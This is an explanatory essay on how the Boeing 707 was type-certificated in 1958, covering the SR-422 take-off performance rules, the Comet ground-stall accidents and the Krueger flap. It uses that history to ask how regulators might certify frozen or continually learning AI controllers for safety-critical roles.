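# The certification of the Boeing 707 as a template for certifying AI in safety-critical roles

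## What type certification is, and who certified the 707

Type certification is how a government decides whether a new aircraft's design is acceptable before the aircraft enters service. If so, the regulator issues a type certificate, a finding that the design, built and operated as specified, meets the airworthiness rules that apply to it. The Boeing 707, the first American jet airliner, received its type certificate in September 1958, before any US airline had run a scheduled jet service. Officials were still revising the take-off rules for jets, and the British Comet, the world's first jet airliner, had already had several accidents.

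Engineers now propose to give safety-critical jobs to learned controllers, another kind of machine that existing rules did not foresee. A learned controller is a system whose mapping from inputs to actions came from fitting to data or from trial and error, rather than from a programmer writing it line by line. The regime that certified the 707 approved a new kind of aircraft before passengers boarded it. Whether it can do the same for learned controllers depends on what the regime consists of. Certifying the 707 took a series of decisions, and a learned controller might pass some steps easily and have trouble with others.

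### The chain of approvals

Type certification begins with an application. Under the current US rules, published online in the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the applicant for an aircraft type certificate submits a form, a three-view drawing and any available preliminary data. The design must generally meet the requirements in force on the application date, so the manufacturer knows which rules to design to. An application for a transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners, normally lapses after five years, so the manufacturer cannot rely on old rules indefinitely. Boeing applied for the 707's certificate on 19 July 1955, according to *Type Certificate Data Sheet No. 4A21* (1973), a summary of the certificate and its limits by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's US regulator.

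The certification basis is the set of rules, amendments and special conditions that a particular design must meet. A special condition is an extra requirement that the regulator sets for one design because the general rules do not cover a novel feature. Under Part 21 of the eCFR, special conditions must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations.

The 707's certification basis was a mixed set of rules. The FAA data sheet lists Part 4b of the Civil Air Regulations, dated December 1953, with its first three amendments; one item from a special regulation; and a group of special conditions and further amendments attached to a letter of 30 October 1957. The regulator sent Boeing that letter more than two years after the application and only seven weeks before the first production aircraft flew. Setting the basis decides what "safe enough" means for a particular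 design, and with a novel machine much of the hard thinking has to happen at this step.

Then the applicant has to show that the design meets the basis. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a public guide that divides the modern process into seven phases, places the certification basis in the second phase and the plans for showing compliance in the third. In those plans the applicant specifies the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will serve as evidence of compliance with each regulation. The FAA judges whether the proposed method is sound. Settling the standard before the evidence comes in makes it harder to choose one that the results happen to satisfy.

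The applicant does most of the testing. Part 21 requires it to do all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance, and to let the FAA do any of its own. The applicant must also show that the test aircraft's parts and materials match the drawings and specifications. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, the applicant may not then change the aircraft before presenting it to the FAA for testing. Without these rules, a manufacturer could get good test results from an aircraft slightly different from the one it plans to sell.

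If the evidence holds up, the regulator issues the type certificate, which approves the type design: the drawings, specifications, materials and processes that define the product. The eCFR text requires the FAA to find that the design meets the applicable requirements, or that other factors compensate for any it misses, and that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. This last clause lets the regulator refuse a design that satisfies every written rule but is still dangerous. It is a sensible backstop for aircraft, because engineers have a fair idea of how metal and hydraulics fail, but a regulator would find it very hard to make the same finding for a controller whose failures nobody can list.

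A type certificate approves a design but does not by itself authorise any aeroplane to fly. The textbook *Airworthiness* states that a separate document, the airworthiness certificate, must authorise operation. Between the two comes the production certificate, which the FAA's *Production Certificates* describes as an approval to manufacture duplicates of an approved design, granted after an audit of the manufacturer's quality system. Boeing's was Production Certificate No. 700.

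Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which records that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain one "without further showing", so it does not have to prove the design again for each aircraft. Applying the evidence from a few test aircraft to the whole fleet relies on the claim that the copies are the same as the original in every respect that matters. Much of the later argument about learned systems depends on that claim.

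The approval also has edges. A type certificate covers an aircraft "operated as specified", and the FAA data sheet spells out what this meant for early 707s:

| Matter | Limit |
|---|---|
| Altitude | 42,000 feet |
| Speed (707-131 version) | 0.884 of the speed of sound, at 24,900 feet and above |
| Landing weight (707-131 version) | 190,000 pounds |
| Wing flaps (707-131 version) | no extension above 20,000 feet |
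| Minimum crew | pilot, copilot and flight engineer |
| Passengers | 179, or 189 with four inflatable escape chutes |

Some of the limits governed routine procedure. Crews had to burn most of the fuel in the centre section before drawing on the outboard reserve tanks, because fuel far out on the wing reduced the bending loads on it. The regulator's finding applies only within limits like these. The certificate gives no assurance about a 707 at 43,000 feet, but it does not imply that the aircraft would break up there. Airlines can also choose, or be made, to be more careful than the limits require. American Airlines planned to fly its 707s with the minimum crew of three, but after its pilots struck for 23 days from 19 December 1958, it put a fourth person in the cockpit.

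The last link operates after delivery. Under Part 21, the holder of a type certificate must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. These include engine failures, fires caused by a system fault, significant structural defects, and the loss of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument on the same flight. The regulator can respond with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or restrict every aircraft of a type already in service. The eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002) sets two conditions for issuing one: an unsafe condition exists in a product, and it is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. Here too the regime relies on aircraft sharing a design, which is why a crack in one is a reason to inspect the others.

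### Who certified the 707

In 1958 two bodies shared this work in the United States. President Franklin Roosevelt had created them in 1940 by splitting an earlier authority, as the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration* recounts. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules, investigated accidents and regulated the airlines' business. The Civil Aeronautics Administration certified aircraft and airmen, enforced the rules and ran air traffic control. Both were part of the Department of Commerce, but the Board acted independently of the Secretary.

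So the officials who approved Boeing's design had not written the rules they were applying, and would not have led the inquiry if a 707 had crashed. The Board could write rules that helped its own investigators. In August 1957 it required flight data recorders, at first only on large aircraft certified to fly above 25,000 feet, which would include the new jets. According to the FAA's chronology of its own history (FAA, 2022), the Board reasoned that the recorders would be invaluable in investigating accidents.

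Boeing's project began well before this arrangement ended. The company flew a prototype, the 367-80 or "Dash 80", on 15 July 1954. It had built the aircraft largely by hand, for $16 million and with no committed customers, as a demonstrator for both a military tanker and an airliner. The Dash 80 was never certified, and its fuselage was narrower than the 707's, at 132 inches against 148. Boeing learned a great deal from flying it, but the type certificate had to be based on the production design.

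The first production 707 flew on 20 December 1957. The type certificate followed on 18 September 1958, a little over three years after the application. Pan American World Airways opened scheduled service between New York and Paris on 26 October, 38 days after the certificate. British Overseas Airways Corporation had already started transatlantic jet service on 4 October, flying the redesigned Comet 4 between London and New York.

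By then the coming of the jets and a run of mid-air collisions had led Congress to vote to reorganise the regulators. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, creating the Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967. According to a historical chapter by the FAA, the new agency formally existed from the signing but would begin operations only 60 days after its first Administrator took office. Elwood Quesada, a retired Air Force general, did so on 1 November. The Agency therefore began work on 31 December 1958, when it replaced the Civil Aeronautics Administration and took over safety rulemaking from the Board.

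The Civil Aeronautics Administration certified the first 707, although the FAA is commonly said to have done so. When the 707 received its certificate, the FAA was a new agency with no Administrator, and it could not certify anything for more than three months. The mistake is understandable, because the 1973 revision of the certificate's data sheet has the FAA's name at the top. Only the entry on the certification basis, which refers to the older body's letter of October 1957, shows the earlier history. The FAA did certify the jets that came next, beginning with the Douglas DC-8 on 31 August 1959, and it approved later versions of the 707.

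Sources also differ on the day the 707 was certified. The FAA's chronology gives 23 September, while the data sheet gives 18 September for both the approval of the model and the issue of the certificate. 18 September is the better date because the data sheet is part of the certificate and the chronology was compiled later. The same body was in charge on both dates.

The institutional detail matters when using the 707 as a template, because the regulatory system changed within months of approving the aircraft. From 1959 a single agency, the Federal Aviation Agency, both wrote the safety rules and applied them. Congress left some checks with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which still determined the probable cause of accidents and also heard appeals when the Agency suspended or revoked a certificate. In 1967 accident investigation passed to a new body, the National Transportation Safety Board.

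### A learned controller in the chain

Suppose a company wants to install a neural network that issues collision-avoidance advice. The network takes in the distance, bearing, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, and outputs an instruction to the pilot to carry on, turn left or turn right. A conventional program would contain thresholds that one engineer wrote and another can read, in rules such as "if the other aircraft is ahead, to the right, and less than a set number of seconds away, turn left."

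A neural network has nothing of that sort to read. It is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with coefficients called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's advice matches the right answers in a large collection of example encounters. Engineers choose the examples, the size of the network and the measure of a good match, but they don't choose the individual weights. Reading the weights gives little idea of what the network will advise in an encounter unlike any of the examples.

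Calling such a controller "learned" doesn't specify whether it is still learning. The developer of a frozen model ends training before release and installs the same fixed weights in every aircraft. A continuing learner keeps adjusting its weights in use, based on its encounters.

On paper, a frozen model fits the chain of approvals well. Its weights can go into the type design alongside the drawings. Production is easier than it was for Boeing, because a computer can copy a file exactly, while a factory can copy a wing only within tolerances. Airworthiness directives also make sense, because if the network gives bad advice in some encounter, every copy with the same inputs will give the same bad advice. If the developer retrains the network, the regulator can examine the new version as a design change. The difficulty is mostly in the middle of the chain, where someone has to write requirements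 for the network and then decide what tests or analysis would show that it meets them.

If the controller keeps learning in service, the problem affects nearly every link. An aircraft that left the factory in January with the approved model weights has different ones by June, so it no longer conforms to its type design. Aircraft on different routes also come to differ from each other. A fault in one may not exist in the next, which leaves a regulator unsure whom to send a directive to. The test results describe a controller that no aircraft still uses. Part 21 already requires a new type certificate when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the regulator must investigate compliance almost from scratch, but it was written for changes that a manufacturer proposes one at a time, not for changes that the product makes to itself between flights.

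Regulators could approve the learning procedure instead of the weights, much as they already approve manufacturing processes. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because regulators approve a factory's process for making every aircraft the same, while continued learning is meant to change the controller.

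## Writing the rules while the first jets were being certified

By the summer of 1957 manufacturers had sent the Civil Aeronautics Administration a large number of applications to certify turbine-powered airliners, but the performance rules for such aircraft were nearly twelve years old. These rules cover how much runway an aircraft needs, how steeply it must climb after an engine fails, and how heavy it may be in each case. The Civil Aeronautics Board had written them for piston engines. It had since amended the rest of Part 4b, the main body of design rules for airliners, to suit turbine aircraft, and thought the structural, handling and engine-installation rules were in good order. The preamble to the Board's *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1957), known as SR-422, describes the problem with the performance rules.

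Writing better rules would not have solved the problem. Under what the Board called a "non-retroactive" clause in Part 4b, an amendment did not apply to a design if it was adopted after the manufacturer had applied for a type certificate. Boeing had applied on 19 July 1955, so the 707 would have had to meet only Part 4b as it stood that day. Most of the other jets awaiting certification were in the same position. This is fair when the rules are mature, but in 1957 it meant that new rules for jets would not have applied to the first ones.

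### How the Board got round its own clause

The Board adopted SR-422 on 23 July 1957, and it took effect on 27 August. It overrode any contrary provisions of the Civil Air Regulations for every turbine-powered airliner that received its type certificate after that date. The rules that applied to a design had depended on the date of the application. SR-422 used the date of the certificate, which was still in the future for all these designs.

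SR-422 replaced the performance sections of Part 4b with a new code. The other rules stayed as they were on the application date, except that the Administrator of Civil Aeronautics, who headed the certifying body, could add later amendments. These had to be in effect before 27 August 1957, and he had to find them necessary to give turbine aircraft the level of safety that Part 4b generally intended. He also kept his existing power to impose special conditions on a single design.

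The 707's certification basis follows this scheme closely. The entries below come from the FAA data sheet for the type:

| Item | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Part 4b of December 1953, with Amendments 4b-1, 4b-2 and 4b-3 | the general design rules |
| Later amendments listed in Attachment A to the letter of 30 October 1957 | newer design rules that the Administrator added |
| Special conditions in the same letter | extra requirements for this design |
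| Item 2 of SR-422 | the new performance code |
| Part 4b sections on ditching and ice protection | optional requirements that Boeing also met |

The Board changed the performance rules five months before Boeing flew its first production aircraft. It observed that its minimum climb figures mainly affected the maximum weight on the certificate, so a manufacturer whose aircraft fell short could accept a lower weight instead of redesigning the wing. A retroactive rule on structure, by contrast, could have forced a redesign, and the Administrator had to decide on structural amendments one by one.

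### What SR-422 changed

The largest change concerned temperature. Hot air is thin, so on a hot day a jet engine gives less thrust and the wing needs more speed to produce the same lift. The old rules set minimum climb rates at a standard temperature and relied on the margin in those figures to cover hotter days. SR-422 introduced "full temperature accountability", which meant the aircraft had to meet the climb requirements at every temperature in its approved range. Because this made the test harder on hot days, the Board lowered the minimum climb rates. The new rules therefore allowed higher weights than before in cool air and lower weights in hot air. They did not apply full temperature accountability to landing distance. Rulemakers had always handled landing distance by rule of thumb, with a general allowance that included temperature, and long studies had not given the Board a better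 method.

SR-422 also expressed climb as a gradient, the height gained as a percentage of the distance flown, whereas the old rules had used feet per minute. A four-engine aircraft that lost an engine on take-off had to climb at 3 percent with its wheels up, or 30 feet for every 1,000 feet forward. That takes about 365 feet per minute at 120 knots and about 490 at 160 knots. The gradient determines whether an aircraft clears a hill beyond the runway, whatever its speed. The old rules had demanded a higher rate of climb from aircraft with higher stalling speeds, a complication that the gradient removed.

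The third change concerned the crew. Boeing had to write down the procedures behind its performance figures, and the Administrator had to find that crews of average skill could carry them out consistently in service. The procedures had to allow for reasonable delays and could not depend on devices nobody had proved reliable. Take-off calculations also had to be cautious about wind, counting at most half of a headwind and at least one and a half times a tailwind. Without rules like these, the flight manual would have listed distances that only a test pilot could achieve, because a test pilot who knows that an engine is about to be cut will react faster than an airline pilot who doesn't.

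The Board expected to improve the requirements "due to the present limited operating experience with turbine-powered transport airplanes", and it named the landing rules as a likely place to start. It would consider moving the code into the permanent regulations only after practical use had reasonably verified it.

### Testing the aircraft

Alvin "Tex" Johnston, Boeing's chief of flight test, flew the first production 707 on 20 December 1957. Boeing used the aircraft for flight and certification testing, then prepared it for airline service and delivered it to Pan American on 30 November 1958 (This Day in Aviation, 2023).

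By then Boeing had three and a half years of experience with the prototype. Aviation Week's *Boeing 707 Flight Testing*, which looks back at a report the magazine ran in June 1956, describes early high-speed runs in which the airflow separated at the rudder. The buffeting ripped the flight engineer's panel from its mounts.

The number of flight-test hours is less certain. Pilotfriend's *Boeing 707*, a page on an enthusiasts' website, reports that the prototype flew more than 1,000 hours over four years, and that the total exceeded 1,650 once the first three production aircraft had completed their certification flights. That leaves roughly 650 hours for the production design. This is a weak source for an important number, but the total is at least plausible. Boeing used five aircraft and 1,443 flight hours for the much larger 747 between February and December 1969, according to *747 Flight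 Test Certification* (1970).

Boeing's test pilots flew the 707 before the government's pilots did. Civil Aeronautics Administration policy required a manufacturer's test pilots to certify that they had flown at least every manoeuvre needed to prove compliance. Aviation Week's *Joe Tymczyszyn, career FAA pilot, died* credits Joseph Tymczyszyn, a career government pilot, with flight-testing the first 707 and the first DC-8. He later shared the first Iven C. Kincheloe Award with James Gannett, a Boeing test pilot, and Airways' *12/20/1957* connects the award to the 707's certification flights.

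SR-422 set out much of what these pilots had to show. To find the stalling speed, they let the aircraft slow by no more than one knot per second until it stalled or reached the slowest speed at which they could still control it. They had to measure the distance needed to accelerate, lose an engine and stop, and the distance needed to continue the take-off after losing the engine. Boeing could calculate a take-off path by joining separately measured segments, but then had to fly complete take-offs to check that the calculated path was conservative.

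The data sheet shows how one such measurement became an operating limit. The early 707's engines each gave 11,200 pounds of thrust, or 13,000 when the crew injected water. If an engine fails, the extra thrust on the other side turns the nose harder, so the rudder needs more airspeed to hold the aircraft straight. The minimum speed for keeping control was therefore 111 knots without water and 122 with it. SR-422 required the take-off safety speed, at which the aircraft must be able to climb away on its remaining engines, to be at least 1.1 times that minimum. Water injection raised this lower limit on the safety speed from about 122 knots to 134.

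While the tests went on, the airlines were impatient to train their crews. They had ordered several hundred turbine airliners at a cost of nearly two billion dollars. On 20 June 1958 the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Provisional Certification and Operation of Multiengine Turbine-Powered Transport Airplanes* (1958) created a halfway stage, the provisional type certificate. To get one, a manufacturer needed:

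- a type certificate already held for an earlier airliner;
- at least 100 hours flown on an aircraft of the new type;
- every manoeuvre flown that the flight rules required;
- an official test programme already under way.

An airline could then use the aircraft for crew training, service tests and rehearsals of airline operations, but not to carry paying passengers, cargo or mail. The words "provisional airworthiness" had to appear beside each entrance in letters at least two inches high. Airlines asked to carry cargo and mail, but the Board refused for the time being. It also refused the pilots' union's request for more than 100 hours because it thought the minimum adequate for flights of this kind. The provisional certificate lasted up to six months. If the full certificate came sooner, the provisional one remained valid for up to 60 days afterward, long enough to send aircraft back to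 the factory for any changes the certification tests had made necessary.

Pan American received a 707 on 15 August 1958, nearly five weeks before the type certificate was issued, and used it to train crews, according to Airways' *8/15/1958*. The aircraft presumably flew under the new provisional rules. Airlines and officials could learn about fuel management, dispatching and air traffic control before any passenger depended on them.

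### Two revisions in two years

The Board had promised to revise SR-422, and it did so within a year. All three editions appear in the Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 10* (1959):

| Edition | Adopted | Compulsory for type certificates issued |
|---|---|---|
| SR-422 | 23 July 1957 | after 27 August 1957 |
| SR-422A | 2 July 1958 | after 30 September 1958 |
| SR-422B | 9 July 1959 | after 29 August 1959 |

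Some of the changes in SR-422A fixed defects that emerged only when people tried to apply the first edition, SR-422. That edition had required the aircraft to accelerate "on or near the ground" to its take-off safety speed, but it was unclear whether the wheels had to stay on the runway until then. Different readings gave markedly different performance figures. The Board decided that the aircraft could lift off before reaching that speed, subject to new limits on the speed at which the pilot began to raise the nose.

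SR-422 had based the required take-off distance only on a take-off with a failed engine, on the assumption that this was the worst case. The new edition, SR-422A, required the manufacturer to also measure the distance with all engines running, multiply it by 1.15, and use the longer of the two distances. If an aircraft needs 8,000 feet with an engine out and 7,200 feet with all engines running, the second figure becomes 8,280 feet, which is then the required distance. The extra 15 percent allows for the small variations of daily flying, which affect far more take-offs than engine failures do.

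Some changes made the rules stricter, but SR-422A lowered the climb gradient required for a balked landing, in which the pilot gives up the approach at the last moment and climbs away. SR-422 had required a 4 percent gradient at full take-off thrust. Because a jet engine takes several seconds to build up thrust from idle, SR-422A allowed only the thrust available eight seconds after the pilot moved the throttles, and lowered the gradient to 3.2 percent. It added a further weight limit on landing to compensate. The Board had also considered letting manufacturers show the climb with the flaps and wheels as they would be five seconds into the manoeuvre. It dropped that idea because it expected it to lead to more complicated designs and worse operating procedures.

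Where the Board had no evidence, it kept the cautious figure. The airlines argued strongly that several new factors, including the one on all-engine distance, were too high and should be lowered until there was more experience. The Board replied that it would reduce them only when experience showed them to be "in fact overly conservative", and offered to reconsider when someone supplied the data. There is little evidence at first about a new kind of machine, so the early rules depend heavily on which default the regulator chooses.

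SR-422A became compulsory for designs certificated after 30 September 1958. The 707 received its type certificate on 18 September, twelve days before the deadline, but the documents contain no evidence that Boeing was racing to meet it. The Board said it set the cut-off because experience under SR-422 suggested that about two months was enough time for a manufacturer to show compliance, and because it wanted uniform rules for most turbine aircraft. For designs certificated before the deadline, manufacturers could use either edition, as long as they complied with all of it. Boeing used SR-422 for the 707. The Lockheed Electra, a turboprop, was also certificated before the deadline, on 22 August 1958 according to the FAA chronology.

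By the time of the third edition, the new Federal Aviation Agency had taken over rulemaking, and it finished work that the Board had begun in its 1958 review. SR-422B again cited experience from certification, this time to justify a new way of setting the speed at which the pilot raises the nose. It also eased one margin for twin-engine aircraft from 1.0 to 0.8 percent, based on a statistical analysis. The Agency corrected the speed at which aircraft had to meet another climb requirement, and admitted that it had not considered whether the gradients themselves were right. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1963) records that the Agency amended SR-422B in December 1962 to cover three-engine aircraft. The original code had set figures only for aircraft with two or four engines.

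### Later models under the same certificate

The certificate of September 1958 covered one model, the 707-100. Boeing then added others to it. The 707-200, with more powerful engines, was approved on 5 November 1959. The 707-100B, with turbofan engines and a modified wing, was approved on 1 March 1961, and its short-bodied version on 24 July 1961.

The FAA data sheet lists SR-422 as the performance code for the 707-200, although the regulator approved that model more than two months after SR-422B became compulsory. The cut-off dates applied to the issue of a type certificate, and the 707-200 was added to an existing one. For the 707-100B, the data sheet states that Boeing "chose to comply" with SR-422B instead, but gives no reason. It also lists serial number 17586, the first production 707, among the turbofan aircraft, so the airframe that Boeing had flown to show compliance with SR-422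 later came under SR-422B.

Weight limits also came in steps, each with its own conditions. The maximum ramp weight was 248,000 pounds for the 707-131 and 258,000 pounds for the 707-124. At the higher weight, a 707-124 crew could fly at the normal speed limits if the aircraft's centre of gravity lay at least 18 percent of the way back along the average width of the wing. The centre of gravity could be as far forward as 16 percent if they flew no faster than 339 knots. An airline could bring its 707-131s up to the same weights by fitting stronger tyres and making Boeing's modification for extra engine thrust.

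Some permissions were narrower. The 707-200 could carry an engine rated at 16,800 pounds of thrust, but crews generally had to limit it to 15,800, the rating of the engine it replaced. Additions to the flight manual allowed exceptions, including one for La Paz, Bolivia, where the airport lies at about 13,000 feet and the thin air leaves little thrust to spare. With these limits, the regulator could approve the part of the design that Boeing had tested without guessing about the rest.

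The provisional rules worked because officials treated each edition as something to test. As they certified aircraft, they learned which words were ambiguous and which limits penalised good designs for no benefit, and they changed the text within months. It also helped that experience with one aircraft could improve the rule for the next, because a take-off distance is the same kind of quantity for an Electra as for a 707. Regulators now drafting rules for machine learning can easily copy the schedule of revisions, but they will also need measurements that mean the same thing for different learned controllers.

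Revising the rules in editions had a weakness, though, because a new edition normally did not apply to designs already certificated. The Agency faced this problem in 1959, when studies showed that all turbine aircraft needed wider sideways clearance from obstacles after take-off. It left the change out of SR-422B and began preparing a separate proposal to amend all three editions together, so that it would also apply to aircraft already in service. The new rule on when to raise the nose, however, applied only to designs certificated after 29 August 1959.

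## The take-off stall and the Krueger flap

The rule on when to raise the nose addressed a hazard that had already wrecked two Comets on take-off, within five months of each other. Neither accident involved metal fatigue, the problem for which the Comet is now remembered.

### Rome and Karachi

On 26 October 1952 a British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) Comet with 35 passengers and eight crew began its take-off run at Rome, bound for Cairo. The pilot lifted the nose at 75 to 80 knots and pulled back further at 112 knots to leave the ground. The aircraft rose and its left wing dropped. The pilot levelled it, but the whole aircraft began to shake. Suspecting a stall, he tried twice to correct it with the control column, without effect. The Comet sank back onto its wheels and bounced. Its speed had stopped increasing, which the pilot took for a loss of engine thrust, and by then too little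 runway remained to stop. The aircraft ran off the end, hit a mound of earth and slid for 270 yards, losing its landing gear. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale*, everyone survived, and the only injuries were a cut finger and a case of slight shock.

On 3 March 1953, a Canadian Pacific Airlines Comet on its delivery flight tried to take off from Karachi at night and never became airborne. It plunged into a dry drainage canal and struck the embankment, killing all five crew and all six passengers. They were the first people to die in a jet airliner crash. Australian Aviation's *Profile* recounts that the aircraft was on its way to Australia to open a service between Sydney and Vancouver. The airline cancelled its order for a second Comet.

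Investigators at first blamed the pilots for raising the nose too far. The report on the Rome accident noted that de Havilland's handbook warned crews against this because the aircraft would then accelerate poorly. The warning counted against the pilot, but it also suggests that de Havilland knew about the effect before the accident and relied on pilots to avoid it.

Later work found a fault in the Comet's design. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, it lost lift and the engines took in air less effectively. De Havilland drooped the wing's leading edge and added fences, thin upright plates that limit the flow of air along the wing towards the tip. Australian Aviation gives the drooped leading edge as the remedy, while Smithsonian magazine also credits revised instructions to pilots. Because both changes were made, the absence of further accidents of this kind does not show how much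 each one helped.

### How an aircraft stalls on the runway

A wing's lift depends on its speed and on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. When an aircraft in flight raises its nose, it soon begins to climb. The air then comes at it from slightly above, so the angle of attack increases less than the nose angle does. On a runway, the aircraft can only move along the ground, so each degree the nose rises adds a full degree to the angle of attack.

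The extra angle gives more lift up to a critical angle. Beyond that, the air can no longer follow the curve of the wing's upper surface and separates, breaking into eddies, so lift falls and drag rises steeply. In flight, a pilot soon notices because the aircraft sinks. On the runway, the wheels still carry much of the weight, and the main symptom may be that the airspeed needle stops moving.

The aircraft's acceleration depends on how much thrust remains after drag and the friction of the wheels:

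acceleration = g × (thrust − drag − friction) ÷ weight

An imaginary aircraft weighs 100,000 pounds and has 20,000 pounds of thrust, about what the Comet's four engines produced. If drag and friction total 8,000 pounds at 110 knots, the remaining 12,000 pounds of thrust accelerates it at 0.12 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, or about 2.3 knots every second. The aircraft reaches 120 knots in under five seconds, using about 850 feet of runway.

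Now suppose the pilot holds the nose too high and the resistance jumps to 19,000 pounds, leaving only 1,000 pounds of thrust for acceleration. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so the resistance equals the thrust at about 113 knots and the aircraft can go no faster. If it needs 120 knots to fly, it will not take off in that attitude, however long the runway is.

This is a ground stall, in which the wing loses lift and drag rises because the pilot has raised the nose too far during the take-off run. The Comet's engines probably made it worse. They sat inside the wing roots, and at a steep angle the air reached them at lower pressure, which reduced their thrust. The Rome pilot may therefore have been partly right to suspect the engines.

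To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, wait for the airflow to reattach, and then accelerate again. This uses up runway, and a pilot nearing the end of the runway will be very reluctant to lower the nose.

### How a Krueger flap works

Swept-wing jets were short of lift at low speeds for a more general reason. Peter Rudolph's *High-Lift Systems on Commercial Subsonic Airliners* (1996), a report for NASA, explains that early airliners cruised at only about twice their take-off and landing speeds, so one wing shape could serve for both. Jets cruised much faster, so their designers swept the wings back and made each square foot carry more weight. Each square foot then needed to produce more lift at low speed, but sweep reduced the lift it could produce.

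As take-off and landing speeds rose, airports around the world had to lengthen their runways. This could not continue indefinitely, because long runways are expensive and tyres have speed limits, so designers turned to devices that change the wing's shape for take-off and landing. They added increasingly elaborate flaps at the back of the wing. At the front, as Rudolph describes, they moved from fixed leading edges to the simple Krueger flap, and later to more complicated devices.

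The German engineer Werner Krüger invented the flap in 1943 and tested it in wind tunnels at Göttingen. It is a panel that lies flush with the underside of the wing, close to the front, during cruise. According to Abbott Aerospace's *Analysis And Design Of Composite And Metallic Flight Vehicle Structures*, an engineering handbook that draws on Rudolph's report, the panel opens by turning on a hinge at its forward end. It swings down and then forward until its edge seals against the underside of the fixed leading edge. It then stands at 60 to 80 degrees to the horizontal.

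The open panel gives the wing a blunter, more curved nose. At a high angle of attack, air must flow up and around the leading edge, and on a wing shaped for fast cruising this turn is sharp. The open flap makes the turn gentler, so the air stays attached to the wing at a steeper angle and the wing can produce more lift before it stalls. The Comet's permanently drooped leading edge helped in a similar way, but a Krueger flap folds away, so the designer can keep a sharper leading edge for cruising.

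Abbott Aerospace places the 707's simple Krueger flap on the inboard wing. Other descriptions of the early 707-120 and 707-320 place it more specifically between the inner and outer engines. On later versions, Krueger flaps covered more of the leading edge.

An aircraft on its main wheels can tip back only until the rear fuselage touches the runway, so a leading-edge flap can prevent a ground stall by raising the wing's stalling angle above that limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tail touches at 12 degrees and the wing stalls at 11. A pilot who pulls back too hard can then stall the wing without leaving the ground. If the flap raises the stalling angle to 14 degrees, the tail touches first. The pilot can still scrape the tail, and the drag will still be higher than usual, but the wing will not stall.

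### Why Boeing fitted it

Boeing is commonly said to have added the flap in response to the Comet accidents. The usual source is *The Road to the 707* (1991), a memoir by the Boeing engineer William Cook. According to the account based on it, Boeing tested a fixed version of the flap on the Dash 80 prototype, with a skid under the rear fuselage so that the aircraft could take off with its tail dragging along the runway. The production flap would prevent a stall even at that angle.

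The timing fits, since the Dash 80 first flew sixteen months after the Karachi accident. The skid is better evidence, because dragging the tail along a runway makes sense if Boeing was worried about raising the nose too far, but not if it only wanted lower landing speeds. Still, a participant's memoir from more than thirty years later is weak evidence of motive. Rudolph's history also gives a second motive, because a swept-wing jet needed more low-speed lift whether or not any Comet had crashed. The Comet accidents probably explain how Boeing tested the flap and why it took the tail-down attitude seriously, but they may not be the only reason the 707 had the flap.

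Sources disagree about when the flap entered production. Some reference works report that Boeing tested it on the prototype, the Dash 80, on 15 July 1954 and first used it in production on the 727, which first flew in February 1963. The test date is doubtful because the Dash 80 made its maiden flight that day, and Boeing is unlikely to have tried out an experimental flap on a maiden flight. The claim about the 727 conflicts with descriptions of the early 707s and is probably wrong. But none of these accounts gives a month for the first production flap, so it is unclear whether the 707s delivered in 1958 already had it.

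It is also unclear whether a regulator required the flap. SR-422, the performance code for the first 707s, had no test for raising the nose too far. The special conditions in the letter of October 1957 may have included one, but the FAA data sheet refers to them without reproducing them. The British authorities insisted on such a test, but they raised the matter later, over a later model. Boeing most likely chose the flap on its own initiative, knowing what had happened to the Comet.

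### Three versions of the take-off speeds

The American rules on this hazard developed over three editions of the special regulation, each of which introduced one speed. SR-422 used V2, the take-off safety speed described earlier. The later editions added the rotation speed, VR, at which the pilot begins to raise the nose, and the minimum unstick speed, VMU, the lowest speed at which the aircraft can leave the ground and safely continue the take-off.

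In SR-422 the Civil Aeronautics Board set a minimum V2 but no rotation speed. For an ordinary jet, V2 had to be at least 1.2 times the stalling speed. A propeller aircraft with more than two engines needed only 1.15 times, presumably because its propellers blow air over the wings and delay the stall. The stalling speed came from a test in the air, with the engines idling or producing no thrust. Such a test can't reveal a ground stall, which depends on whether the engines can overcome the drag while the wheels are still on the runway. An aircraft could therefore meet the 1.2 rule comfortably and still behave as the Comet had at Rome.

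The table leaves out the limits that concern steering after an engine failure.

| Edition | Lowest V2 for an ordinary jet | Limits on raising the nose |
|---|---|---|
| SR-422 (1957) | 1.2 times stalling speed | no minimum speed |
| SR-422A (1958) | 1.2 times stalling speed | VR at least 95 percent of the minimum V2, and at least 110 percent of the lowest speed for a hazard-free lift-off with all engines running |
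| SR-422B (1959) | 1.2 times stalling speed | even with the fastest practicable rotation, lift-off at no less than 110 percent of VMU with all engines running, or 105 percent with one failed |

The Civil Aeronautics Board introduced the rotation speed when it let aircraft lift off before reaching V2. Jets gain speed quickly, especially when lightly loaded, and tend to overshoot the speed at which they lift off, so keeping every aircraft on the runway until V2 would have made take-offs needlessly long. Under SR-422A, aircraft only had to reach V2 by a height of 35 feet. The preamble lists "a relatively high drag condition or a ground stall" among the hazards that the 10 percent margin should prevent.

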